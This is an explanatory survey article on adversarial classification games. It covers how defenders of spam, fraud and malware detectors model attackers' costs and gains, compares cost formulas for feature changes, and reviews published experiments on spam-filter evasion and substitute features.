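# Specifying attacker costs and payoffs in adversarial classification games

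## The detection game and the attacker's payoff

An adversarial classification game is a mathematical model of the contest between a machine-learning detector and an attacker who alters malicious inputs to evade it. Researchers have built such games for spam and phishing filters, card-fraud alarms, network intrusion detection and malware scanners. The detector is a classifier, a program that labels each email, transaction or file malicious or benign, and its operator is the defender. Because the attacker adapts to the detector, the defender has to predict that adaptation to know how well the detector will perform. The prediction depends on what it costs the attacker to change an input and what the attacker gains by evading detection.

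A detector works on features, measured properties such as whether an email contains a certain word or how large a card payment is. It can label a benign input malicious (a false positive) or pass a malicious one (a false negative). These errors rarely cost the defender the same. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, note that delivering genuine mail can be critical to an email provider's business, while missed spam raises processing and storage costs. Defenders commonly choose the threshold, the score at which the detector flags an input, by weighing the costs of the two errors and the frequency of malicious inputs. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014) argues that this method is optimal only when no rational attacker is trying to avoid detection. An attacker who learns the threshold can alter inputs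 so that they aren't flagged, and the error rates the defender used to choose the threshold then no longer hold.

The attacker starts with what Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call the ideal instance, the input the attacker would send if there were no detector. For a spammer, this is the email with the best sales pitch. Li and Vorobeychik use the malicious examples in the training data as ideal instances because they assume these examples show what attackers want to send. That is reasonable for data from before the detector went into service, but later data may consist of messages that spammers have already edited. For this reason, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, build a model in which the defender sees only the altered features.

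A defender could avoid specifying the attacker's payoff by assuming that the attacker profits from every error the detector makes. Brückner and Scheffer object that a fraudster's profit from phished accounts is not simply the reverse of an email provider's goal of catching spam with few false positives. Assuming the worst can also reduce accuracy. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained an image classifier against a worst-case opponent, and it labelled 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for a classifier with ordinary training. The classifier lost accuracy because it was trained to block attacks that nobody had a motive to make. The same problem applies to spam and fraud detection, although the size of the loss may differ because the experiment used photographs and small pixel changes.

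### The payoff and the best response

Write x for the ideal instance, x′ for the input the attacker actually sends, G for the gain and c(x, x′) for the cost of changing one into the other. Leaving x alone costs nothing. The attacker's utility is then

- G − c(x, x′) if x′ passes the detector;
- −c(x, x′) if the detector flags x′.

The formulation derives from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) and *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). Later work adds budgets and penalties for getting caught.

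If the detector passes x, the attacker's best response is to send it unchanged and collect G. If the detector flags x, sending it unchanged yields zero, and sending a changed input that is still flagged yields less than zero. A changed input that passes yields G minus the cost of the change, so the best option among these is the lowest-cost one, whose cost m is the minimal evasion cost. The attacker therefore makes that change if m is below G and otherwise sends x unchanged. If no available change gets the input past the detector, m is infinite and the same rule applies.

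When m equals G, the attacker is indifferent, so a model needs a rule for what the attacker does. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) has the player stay put in that case.

The derivation assumes, first, that the gain is all or nothing. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the attacker's benefit rises steadily with the detector's score. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), the attacker tries to look as benign as possible while keeping the cost of its changes low. Such an attacker may go well past the threshold, stopping only when the cost of improving the score further exceeds the benefit. An all-or-nothing gain is more natural for a filter that either delivers a message or blocks it. A graded gain suits cases where the score itself has consequences, or where the attacker is unsure of the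 threshold and wants a margin.

The derivation also assumes that the attacker knows the detector. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) relaxes this for people who know only a set of classifiers that might be in use, and who prefer a change that is certain to pass, even at a higher cost, to one that will probably pass. Because their change has to satisfy every classifier in the set, it never costs less than the lowest-cost change that satisfies the real one alone.

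### A spam filter with three features

Suppose a spam filter gives a message 3 points for naming a certain product and 2 for linking to a shop, and subtracts 2 if it contains a line of ordinary office text. The filter flags any message that scores 2 or more. The spammer's ideal instance has the name and the link but no office text. Per batch of messages, dropping the name costs the spammer $4, dropping the link costs $6, and adding office text costs $1. The cost of making several changes is the sum of their separate costs. A batch that gets through is worth $8 to the spammer.

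| Change to the ideal instance | Score | Result | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Add office text | 3 | Flagged | 1 | −1 |
| Drop name | 2 | Flagged | 4 | −4 |
| Drop link | 3 | Flagged | 6 | −6 |
| Drop name, add office text | 0 | Passes | 5 | 3 |
| Drop link, add office text | 1 | Passes | 7 | 1 |
| Drop name and link | 0 | Passes | 10 | −2 |
| Drop name and link, add office text | −2 | Passes | 11 | −3 |

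No single edit gets the message past the filter, but four combinations do, and the cheapest costs 5. A delivered batch is worth 8, so the spammer drops the name and adds the office text, for a net gain of 3 per batch. If a delivered batch were worth only 4, every edit would lose money, so the spammer would leave the message unchanged and the filter would block it.

The defender can use the same table. Suppose the filter stops giving credit for office text. The spammer can then get through only by dropping both the name and the link, which costs at least 10, so evasion is no longer worthwhile. But the filter now also flags a genuine office email with a shop link, because its score rises from 0 to 2. Whether the change is worthwhile depends partly on the spammer's costs and gain. If a batch were worth 12, the spammer would still evade the new filter, and the defender would gain very little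 in return for the extra false positives.

The number of attackers who find evasion profitable matters for the same reason. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) uses published accuracy figures for an image classifier. Hardening the classifier lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If errors on manipulated and unaltered images are equally harmful, the unhardened version is the better choice whenever attackers manipulate fewer than about 17% of the inputs.

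### Only the ratio of gain to cost matters to the attacker

Multiplying the gain G and every cost c in the table by the same positive number k turns each utility U into kU, so the spammer still makes the same edit. The decision to evade depends only on whether G/m exceeds 1. A defender can therefore set the gain to 1 and state costs as fractions of it, which here are 0.5 for the name, 0.75 for the link and 0.125 for the office text. This helps because it may be easier to judge that losing the product name halves the value of a message than to find out what a spammer earns.

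The costs must also keep their proportions to one another. If dropping the link cost 3 instead of 6 and nothing else changed, the least costly way to evade detection would be to drop the link and add office text, at a total cost of 4. The spammer would still evade detection, but with a different message.

Published models fix the scale in different ways, so copying a cost from one to another is risky. Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so the gain is 2 and any change costing less than 2 is worth making. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, show that a gain of 1 with half the cost leads to the same choices. A change that costs 1.5 is worth making on the first scale, but anyone who copies the 1.5 into a model with a gain of 1, without halving it, will predict that nobody makes the change. *Ambiguous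 Strategic Classification* includes an explicit parameter that weights gain against cost.

The rule applies only to the attacker's choices. The defender's losses have a separate scale. A budget or penalty must be multiplied by the same factor for the attacker's choices to stay the same.

### Money, time and lost effectiveness

The symbol c covers two kinds of loss. Some changes, such as registering a new domain or rewriting a template, take money or labour. Others make a successful attack worth less. Lowd and Meek give the example of a card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases to avoid detection and so steals less. In an experiment on review spam, Hardt and colleagues set costs to roughly reflect the revenue a spammer loses. For example, a message built around a link to malware has little purpose once the link is gone.

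The distinction does not affect the best response when the attacker knows for certain what will pass. It matters under uncertainty because the attacker spends money and time whether or not the message arrives, while a weaker sales pitch loses sales only on messages that do arrive. Suppose the spammer who drops the name for 4 and adds office text for 1 has an even chance of getting the edited message through. If the 4 is for work done in advance, the expected utility is ½ × 8 − 5 = −1, and the spammer does not send the message. If the 4 is lost sales, the expected utility is ½ × (8 − 4) − 1 = +1, and the spammer sends it.

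The two kinds of loss also respond differently to a change in the stakes. Suppose the product becomes ten times as profitable, so that the gain rises from 8 to 80. If both costs are labour, their total stays at 5 and the ratio of gain to cost jumps from 1.6 to 16. If dropping the name loses half the sales, that loss rises to 40, the total cost is 41, and the ratio only reaches about 1.95. An edit that destroys the whole value of the message is never worth making, however large the gain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) includes effectiveness in the gain by giving every possible attack its own reward. This is safer for a defender who expects the value of attacks to vary.

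Samsinger and colleagues separate ongoing costs, such as the computing time for each attack, from initial costs, such as gathering intelligence on the target or training a stand-in copy of its detector. Initial costs do not belong in c, because the attacker has already incurred them before choosing an edit. They affect only the decision to start attacking.

### Who moves first

The best response above takes the detector as fixed, as in a Stackelberg game, where the defender commits to a detector and the attacker then responds. Brückner and Scheffer favour this order for spam because senders can experiment with a filter before they write. In simultaneous play neither side sees the other's choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dritsoula and colleagues study a simultaneous detection game and find that the defender must pick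 the classification rule at random, since an attacker could plan around a predictable one. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender can rely on a Nash strategy only if the attacker is rational, the equilibrium is unique and the attacker has no advance information about the detector. An attacker who can probe the filter breaks the last condition. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that in practice the order may depend on who updates faster. Spammers can tailor their messages to a filter that stays in place for months. If the defender retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers are in effect moving first and do better to anticipate the retrained filter. In all these cases the defender needs to know the attacker's gain and cost, which determine the attacker's reply in a Stackelberg game and whether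 the attacker can gain by deviating in a simultaneous one.

### Security games and strategic classification

Much of the recent theory on costs comes from strategic classification, a related model of loan applicants, students and others who adjust their features to obtain a favourable decision. Each person's payoff has the same form as the attacker's, and so does the best response. But in strategic classification everyone may change their features, including people who deserve the favourable label, whereas in a security game such as that of Dalvi and colleagues, only malicious inputs change.

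The best detector depends on whether honest people also adjust their behaviour. Suppose applicants deserve acceptance if they score above 50, and each extra point costs any applicant a tenth of the gain from acceptance. A cut-off of 60 then sorts them perfectly, because those above 50 raise their scores to 60, while the rest would need at least ten more points and so have nothing to gain by trying. If the deserving applicants do not adjust, the same cut-off wrongly rejects those who score between 50 and 60. Dong and colleagues raise this problem for spam, where a filter designed on the assumption that everyone adjusts may reach its best accuracy only if legitimate senders also alter their emails to get past it. They therefore let only the spammers adjust. Findings from strategic classification about costs and best responses thus apply directly to attackers, but its optimal classifiers do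 not suit a setting where honest senders do not adjust.

Research on strategic classification also has to consider whether a change in someone's features is mere gaming. *Strategic Classification* opens with parents who buy an attic full of unread books because a school counts books in the home. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) likewise assumes that changing the features leaves a person's true label the same. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) considers this assumption too restrictive for many applications, since the action that raises a score can also improve what the score is meant to measure. For an attacker, the closest equivalent would be an edit that makes the message harmless, but the attacker would then lose the entire gain from sending it.

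## Choosing a formula for the cost of changing features

The spam filter with three yes/no features needed only three costs, which were added to get the spammer's total. Real detectors may use thousands of features, many of them numeric, and a defender can't list a cost for every possible edited message. A cost formula computes the cost of any change from a smaller set of numbers. Two formulas with the same feature costs can lead to different predictions about which features the attacker will change, and even about whether evasion is worthwhile.

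Most published models use one of the following forms, where dᵢ is the absolute value of the attacker's change to feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit.

| Form | Cost of changing x into x′ | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cost table | Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) | Each change of value has its own price, and prices add up |
| Linear | Σ aᵢdᵢ | Every unit of a feature costs the same, up or down |
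| Weighted L2 distance | √Σ(aᵢdᵢ)² | Changing several features costs less than the sum of the separate changes |
| Weighted L∞ distance | largest aᵢdᵢ | Only the most expensive change counts |
| Squared distance | ½ Σ dᵢ² | Each further unit costs more than the last |
| Separable | max{0, g(x′) − g(x)} | Every input has a cost level g, and the attacker pays only for increases |

### Cost tables and linear costs

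Dalvi and colleagues use the most flexible of the additive costs. For each feature, a table Wᵢ gives the cost of moving from any value to any other. A move can cost more in one direction than in the reverse, and the table can cover categories that have no natural order. For example, a card thief who switches from electronics to groceries may lose most of the resale value, but loses nothing by switching the other way. The drawback is that a feature with k values needs k(k − 1) costs, so a detector that distinguishes 50 types of shop needs 2,450 for that feature alone.

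Lowd and Meek use a linear cost, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|, which requires only one number, aᵢ, per feature. Here xᴬ is the attacker's ideal instance, and aᵢ is larger for features that matter more to the attacker, such as the word that names the product. In the uniform version every aᵢ is 1, so the cost of an email is the number of words the spammer adds or obscures.

The linear formula assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it. This isn't a problem with yes/no features and a single ideal instance, because the message either contains a word or lacks it, so only one change is possible. It can be a problem with numeric features, or when the defender applies one formula to many attackers whose ideal instances differ.

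*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) also allows aᵢ to be zero for a feature the attacker doesn't care about, or infinite for one the attacker must leave alone. Setting aᵢ to zero is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because if a linear detector gives any weight to a zero-cost numeric feature with no natural limit, the attacker can change that feature enough to evade detection at no cost.

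### One attacker under three formulas

Suppose a detector computes a score by multiplying three numeric features by 3, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The attacker must lower this score by 6 to pass. Each feature can change by any amount, at a cost per unit of 6, 2 and 2 respectively.

Under the linear cost, the attacker compares how many points lowering each feature removes per unit of cost. These ratios are 3/6, 2/2 and 1/2, so the attacker has reason to lower only feature 2. Lowering it by 3 removes 6 points and costs 6.

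Under the weighted L2 distance, the cost is √((6d₁)² + (2d₂)² + (2d₃)²). A small change to a second feature now adds very little to the total, so the attacker spreads the changes across features. The changes that minimize the cost are proportional to each feature's weight in the detector divided by the square of its unit cost, which gives 1/3, 2 and 1. The score falls by 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the cost is √(4 + 16 + 4) = √24, or about 4.90.

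Under the weighted L∞ distance, an attacker who changes one feature at a cost of 3 can also change each of the others at a cost of up to 3 without raising the total cost. Changes of 1/2, 3/2 and 3/2 lower the score by 1.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6, at a total cost of 3.

| Formula | Changes to features 1, 2 and 3 | Minimal evasion cost | Best response if the gain is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0, 3, 0 | 6 | Do not evade |
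| Weighted L2 | 1/3, 2, 1 | 4.90 | Evade, for a utility of 0.10 |
| Weighted L∞ | 1/2, 3/2, 3/2 | 3 | Evade, for a utility of 2 |

A general rule confirms these results. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows that the largest score change an attacker can make equals the most it is willing to spend times the dual norm of the detector's weights. The dual norm is the largest drop in score, in points, that the attacker can achieve per unit of cost. Under the linear cost it is the largest of the three ratios above, which is 1. Under L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.22, and under L∞ it is their sum, 2. An attacker that spends 5 can therefore lower its score by 5, 6.12 or 10 points, respectively. It needs a drop of 6, so it succeeds under L2 and L∞ but not under the linear cost.

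The same rule helps the defender decide which weights to reduce. If the defender halves the weight on feature 2 and the attacker still has to remove 6 points, the minimal evasion cost rises from 6 to 12 under the linear cost, from 4.90 to 6.93 under L2, and from 3 to 4 under L∞. An attacker with a gain of 5 now gives up under L2 but still evades under L∞.

Papers also differ in where they put the weights, so a defender who takes weights from a paper has to use its formula too. Nelson and colleagues' formula for L2 is √Σ aᵢdᵢ², which squares dᵢ but not the unit cost aᵢ. With the same unit costs of 6, 2 and 2, the minimal evasion cost is 3 instead of 4.90. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld put the weights in a matrix, whose diagonal entries would have to be 36, 4 and 4 to reproduce the 4.90.

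Most recent work on strategic classification measures cost as a distance, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call L2 by far the most common cost. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adopts their matrix form and lists half a dozen papers from 2021 to 2025 that use the unweighted special case. Omitting the weights assumes that a one-unit change costs the same for every feature, so the result depends on the units. For example, recording payments in cents instead of dollars makes every change to them look a hundred times more expensive. Hardt and colleagues rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation in the data. This removes the arbitrary units, but a one-standard-deviation change in followers may still cost a spammer far more than a one-standard-deviation change in words.

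Under L2 and L∞ distances, later edits to yes/no features add less cost than the first. If each edit on its own costs 1, then n edits cost n under the linear formula, √n under L2 and 1 under L∞, so the hundredth edit adds 1, about 0.05 and 0, respectively. A spammer with a gain of 5 can profitably make up to 4 edits under the linear formula, 24 under L2 and any number under L∞. This discount may be realistic for pasting in a block of innocent text. It is much less realistic for deleting sales words, since the hundredth deletion probably hurts the message at least as much as the first.

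### Squared distance

Brückner and Scheffer use half the squared L2 distance between the original and altered features, averaged over all messages, with no separate weight for each feature. If the gain is all or nothing, squaring the distance doesn't change which edit has the lowest cost, but it can change whether that edit is worth making. In the three-feature example, the cost rises from 4.90 to 12, which exceeds the gain of 5.

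Squaring has a larger effect when the attacker's benefit grows with every point taken off the score. Under an ordinary distance, if the benefit of the first step in some direction exceeds its cost, the same is true of every later step, and the attacker in the model never stops. Under a squared distance, the cost of each further step rises until it exceeds the benefit. Brückner and Scheffer prove that each message then has exactly one best altered version in feature space, reached by moving the original along the direction given by the detector's weights. This lets them replace the attacker's optimisation problem with an equation and train the detector with standard software, although the software may find only a locally best solution.

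How far the sender moves a message depends on how the benefit changes with the classifier's score. If each equal drop in score is worth the same, the sender moves all equally important messages the same distance, including spam that already passes. Brückner and Scheffer's other main version uses a logistic curve, so the benefit of further changes shrinks as the score falls. The proof for both versions requires that the sender can reach every point in feature space. Word features violate this condition because an email can't contain a fraction of a word.

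In their spam experiments, Brückner and Scheffer varied a parameter that multiplies the cost. At a value of 4, the simulated sender added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6. At 1,024, it averaged fewer than one addition and fewer than one deletion per message. Filters trained with the linear and logistic versions beat ordinary ones on later email, most clearly in three collections that covered several years. But Brückner and Scheffer chose the parameter's value by cross-validation on the training data, without using evidence about spammers' actual costs. The results therefore support the squared distance as a way to train filters more than as a description of those costs.

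### Separable costs

Hardt and colleagues propose giving each input x a cost level g(x). Moving from x to x′ costs the difference, g(x′) − g(x), if the level rises and nothing if it falls. For example, a household with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more. The full definition allows different functions for the starting and end points.

In the simplest case, g is a weighted sum of the features. This resembles the linear cost, except that changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Against the earlier detector, the attacker could lower feature 2 by 6 and raise feature 3 by 6. The first change lowers the score by 12 and the second raises it by 6, which gives the required net drop of 6. The first change costs 12 and the second costs −12, so the total cost is zero. Canceling costs this way makes sense if features resemble assets that the attacker can sell for what they cost, but the features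 of an email or a file are rarely like that.

The cost function in Hardt and colleagues' review-spam experiment has this problem. It covers 15 features, with a coefficient of −1 for features that are hard to reduce (such as links and phone numbers), 1 for features that are hard to increase (such as followers) and 0.1 for features that are easy to change (such as the number of words). Hardt and colleagues set negative totals to zero because a spammer gains nothing by losing followers. However, the cut-off applies only to the total, so a spammer in the model can offset the cost of removing links by losing followers. Applying the cut-off to each feature's cost before adding the costs up solves this. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* calls the feature-by-feature version decomposable and compares it with the separable one. When g is a weighted sum, the two agree as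 long as no feature moves in its free direction.

Separable costs are attractive mainly because they make the defender's problem easy. If the detector passes one input with cost level t, every attacker at level t or above can switch to that input at no cost. The defender may as well pass everything at or above t, so the only thing left to choose is the threshold. Hardt and colleagues use this to build an efficient learning algorithm. They also show that for general distances, even closely approximating the best detector is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

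Their proof assumes that everyone adjusts, but the same argument works when only attackers do. Accepting the extra inputs doesn't benefit attackers who could already get through at zero cost, and it can only help honest senders. The best value of t will generally differ between the two cases, as in the earlier example of the applicants' cut-off.

Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs. Any cost function on a finite set of inputs can be written this way, but it may take a very large number of separable costs, and the running time grows exponentially with that number.

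### Finding the cheapest change

Dalvi and colleagues study naive Bayes filters, which add up the evidence from each word. To evade such a filter, the attacker needs the set of changes that removes enough points at the lowest total cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which items of different sizes and values must be chosen to fit a limit, and it too is NP-hard. Starting with the changes that have the lowest cost per point can lead to a higher total cost than necessary. Suppose the attacker must remove 4 points, and one edit removes 3 at a cost of 2 while another removes 4 at a cost of 3. The first edit has the lower cost per point, but an attacker who starts with it still needs the second, for a total cost of 5 instead of 3.

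Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems. They round the scores to whole numbers and calculate the lowest cost of removing each number of points, first with one feature available, then with two, and so on. In the earlier spam-filter example the spammer had to remove 4 points:

- Adding office text removes 2 points for $1, so with this edit alone the spammer can't remove 4.
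- Dropping the product name removes 3 points for $4. Office text covers the remaining point for $1, so 4 points cost $5.
- Dropping the link removes 2 points for $6. Office text covers the other 2 for $1, a total of $7, so $5 remains the best price.

The running time grows with the number of points to remove times the total number of values the features can take. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test that can make the calculation unnecessary. If no change removes as many points per unit of cost as the required drop divided by the gain, evasion would cost the attacker more than the gain. In the three-feature numerical example, the best linear ratio is 1 and the attacker needs 6/5, so the test rules out evasion.

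The problem is much easier with continuous features and a linear cost, because the attacker can change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost by exactly the amount required. Lowd and Meek use this to show that an attacker can evade a linear detector almost optimally without knowing its weights. The attacker starts with one message that the detector flags and one that it passes, then changes the flagged message to match the other, one feature at a time, until the detector passes it. From a point near the boundary, the attacker measures how far each feature must move to change the verdict, which reveals the feature's relative weight. The attacker then returns to the ideal instance and changes only the feature with the highest ratio. For any chosen accuracy ε, the resulting cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the number of test messages grows only polynomially with the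 size of the problem.

Nelson and colleagues show that under L1 cost, an attacker who can evade a detector at cost C can do so by changing a single feature, provided the detector's flagged region is convex (a straight line between any two flagged inputs stays inside the region). Any change with L1 cost C is a weighted average of single-feature changes that each cost C, so if the detector flags all of those, it must also flag their average. This argument fails for L2 cost, where searching for a low-cost evasion can require exponentially many queries.

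Yes/no features are harder even for linear detectors. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. Under the uniform cost, however, the attacker can start from a message that passes, undo any unnecessary changes, and replace two changes with one wherever the message still passes. When no such step remains, the cost is at most twice the minimum. The guarantee depends on every change having the same cost, since otherwise replacing two changes with one could raise the total.

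Lowd and Meek tried this attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to choose from, the median attack changed 23 words to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum-entropy filter. More than half of the successful attacks cost within 17% of the minimum, and none cost more than 50% above it. However, 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the maximum-entropy filter failed at the initial step. If each changed word costs the attacker 1 and getting past the filter gains 20, the median attack would be profitable only against the maximum-entropy filter.

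The form of the cost can determine whether a defender is able to learn a good detector from examples. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a set of detectors on a single numeric feature, each of which passes only isolated points. Learning the right detector is easy if people don't change their feature values. Once everyone can change theirs by a fixed amount, the detectors can produce every possible pattern of decisions on arbitrarily many people, and no amount of data is enough to learn the right one. The construction is artificial, and Filmus and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if both the detectors and the cost can be defined using only arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons. This condition covers linear detectors and all the distances above.

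### Three spam scenarios

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter under three cost functions on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In each scenario the spammer gains 20 for every spam message that gets through. The counts below are for filters that treat blocking a genuine email as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Scenario | Cost | Limit implied by a gain of 20 | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adapted filter |
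|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | – | – | 94 | – |
| Add words | 1 per word | 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Pay per character | 0.1 per character | 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace by synonyms | 1 per word replaced | 20 words | 408 | 164 |

Charging by the character instead of by the word made almost no difference to the ordinary filter, because a gain of 20 covered the cost of disguising nearly every message either way. Restricting the available changes to synonyms mattered more, because each word has only a few and some messages had no combination that would pass the filter at a cost within the gain. The pattern was similar when Dalvi and colleagues made blocking a genuine email a thousand times as bad as missing spam. The ordinary filter then missed 165 spam messages without evasion and 481, 477 and 414 in the three scenarios, while the adapted filter missed 164, 165 and 229.

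The cost formula had a clearer effect on computing time. Working out the spammer's best response took less than 5 milliseconds per email when every word had the same cost, and about 500 milliseconds when a word's cost depended on its length.

The adapted filter was given the spammer's exact costs and gain. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one, assuming the spammer makes the lowest-cost change that gets past the original filter. Relying on such exact assumptions makes the filter fragile. Suppose a spammer in the first scenario adds one innocent word more than necessary, and that word is at least as innocent as any already in the message. The message would then still pass if any one of its words were removed, so it can't be the lowest-cost disguise for any spam, and the adapted filter would treat it like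 any other email. The results therefore show the most a defender could gain from knowing the costs. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but they consider a rough guess plausible.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns in the add-words scenario, and their strategies never settled. The words that spammers added became signs of spam, so spammers stopped using them. The words then stopped indicating spam, and spammers began adding them again. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if every change costs either one unit or an infinite amount, but they leave the general case open.

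### Matching the formula to the attacker

Three properties help a defender choose among these formulas. The first is symmetry, meaning that a change costs as much as its reverse. The linear cost and the distances are symmetric. Symmetry is reasonable for rewording a sentence but wrong for follower counts, because an attacker must work to gain followers but not to lose them. A defender can make the linear cost asymmetric by giving each feature separate weights for increases and decreases. A cost table can already assign different costs to a change and its reverse.

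The second is the triangle inequality, which says that going directly from one value to another never costs more than going through a third. Dalvi and colleagues assume this for their adapted filter because an attacker can always take the indirect route. If a table of estimated prices breaks the rule, the defender can replace the entry for the direct route with the cost of the cheapest route. The squared distance breaks it everywhere. Moving two units at once costs 2, but two moves of one unit cost ½ each. If the cost represents paid work, the attacker would split the job. If it represents lost effectiveness, splitting doesn't help, because the recipient sees only the finished message, and the loss depends on how far that message is from the ideal.

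Adding up the costs of changing each feature makes sense when each change takes its own work, as with editing unrelated words. The L∞ distance suits an attacker whose cost is waiting time and who can wait for several things at once, such as a new domain and a new email account that both need to age. The L2 distance suits attacks in which small departures from the ideal do almost no harm to the attack and large ones ruin it. The squared L2 distance is an additive cost in which each further change to a feature costs more than the last, and it leads to the same edits as the L2 distance when the attacker's gain is all-or-nothing. None of these formulas handles substitute features well, so such features need a different kind of cost function.

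All the formulas also assume that prices stay the same whatever the detector does. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) drops this assumption and treats costs as market prices, which depend on how many people want to change the same features. In that model, raising the acceptance threshold has only a limited effect because prices adjust to offset it. Attackers who buy what they need, such as aged accounts, may face a similar market. If a filter starts to favor older accounts, demand for them will rise, and the price the defender measured earlier will be out of date.

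When the defender can't tell which formula fits, the linear and L∞ formulas give a range for the minimal evasion cost. With the same unit costs, L∞ never exceeds L2, and L2 never exceeds the linear cost, so the minimal evasion costs follow the same order. In the three-feature example they run from 3 to 6. An attacker with a gain of 2 wouldn't evade under any of the three formulas, and one with a gain of 10 would evade under all of them, so the defender needs to choose a formula only for gains between 3 and 6.

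## Substitute features, linked features and impossible changes

An additive cost function sums a separate cost for each changed feature. When a spammer writes "cash" instead of "money", two features change, so the function adds the cost of deleting one word to the cost of inserting another, even though the offer is the same. Li and Vorobeychik call this kind of substitution feature cross-substitution. It also occurs outside spam. For example, several Unix commands can display a file, so a detector trained to look for one of them in malicious scripts can miss a script that uses another.

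### Pricing substitutes

Li and Vorobeychik group features that can stand in for one another, such as synonyms or misspellings, into equivalence classes. Write Fᵢ for the class that contains feature i. For yes/no features, their cost is

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ|xⱼ′ − xᵢ|,

where j ranges over the features in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed, and the term for i is zero if there are none. If the spammer deletes "money" and adds "cash", the formula can compare the old value of "money" with the new value of "cash". Both are 1, so the loss of "money" costs nothing.

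Suppose a filter gives a message 3 points for "money" and 1 for "cash", and flags any message that scores 2 or more. The ideal instance contains "money" but not "cash", aᵢ is 4 for both words, and getting past the filter is worth 3 to the attacker.

| Change | Score | Result | Linear cost | Equivalence-class cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Add "cash" | 4 | Flagged | 4 | 4 |
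| Delete "money" | 0 | Passes | 4 | 4 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 1 | Passes | 8 | 0 |

Under the linear cost, the lowest-cost edit that gets past the filter is deleting "money", which costs 4. The gain is only 3, so the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. Under the equivalence-class cost, the spammer replaces the word and keeps the whole gain. The linear cost also ranks the two successful edits in the wrong order, because replacing the word costs twice as much as deleting it.

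A cost of zero is an extreme assumption, because readers may trust a message less if it offers a "claerance" sale. A defender can account for this by setting a small cost per swap, as Dalvi and colleagues did when they set the cost of a synonym at 1. In the example, any cost below 3 leads to the same prediction.

The formula can give unreasonable costs when a class has three or more words. Suppose the class also includes "funds", with a cost of 4. Taken literally, the formula now gives a cost of 8 for adding "cash" alone, because the terms for "cash" and "funds" both count the new word. Yet it gives a cost of zero for replacing "money" with both "cash" and "funds". A defender can avoid these results by assigning costs to changes in the class as a whole: the full 4 if no member remains, a small cost if another member replaces the original, and a separate cost for each surplus word.

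### Substitutes and the number of features

Substitution affects how many features a detector should use. Developers often drop features that add little accuracy, because a detector with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training data. If most spam in the training data contains "money", the developer may drop "cash" as a feature, and the spammer can then replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores.

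Li and Vorobeychik tested this on the Enron email collection in five rounds, each with 3,172 training messages and 2,000 test messages, half of them spam. They selected between 5 and 1,000 features from a pool of 3,000, choosing those whose frequency differed most between spam and genuine mail. They then trained four types of classifier and simulated an attacker who used a version of Lowd and Meek's search.

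When the attacker could substitute misspelled words, attacks cost much less under the equivalence-class formula than under the linear one, and the difference grew with the size of the classes. A defender who relies on the linear cost will therefore expect too many attackers to give up. The number of features that gave the lowest error was also higher with evasion than without it. This happened under both cost formulas, so substitution isn't the only cause, but it could make error rise much more steeply. An extended version of the work, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), compared substitutions of up to two, three and four letters and found that error rose as the classes grew. All of these attacks are simulations that take the equivalence classes as given, so they show how much low-cost substitutes would matter, but not how much a misspelling costs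 a real spammer.

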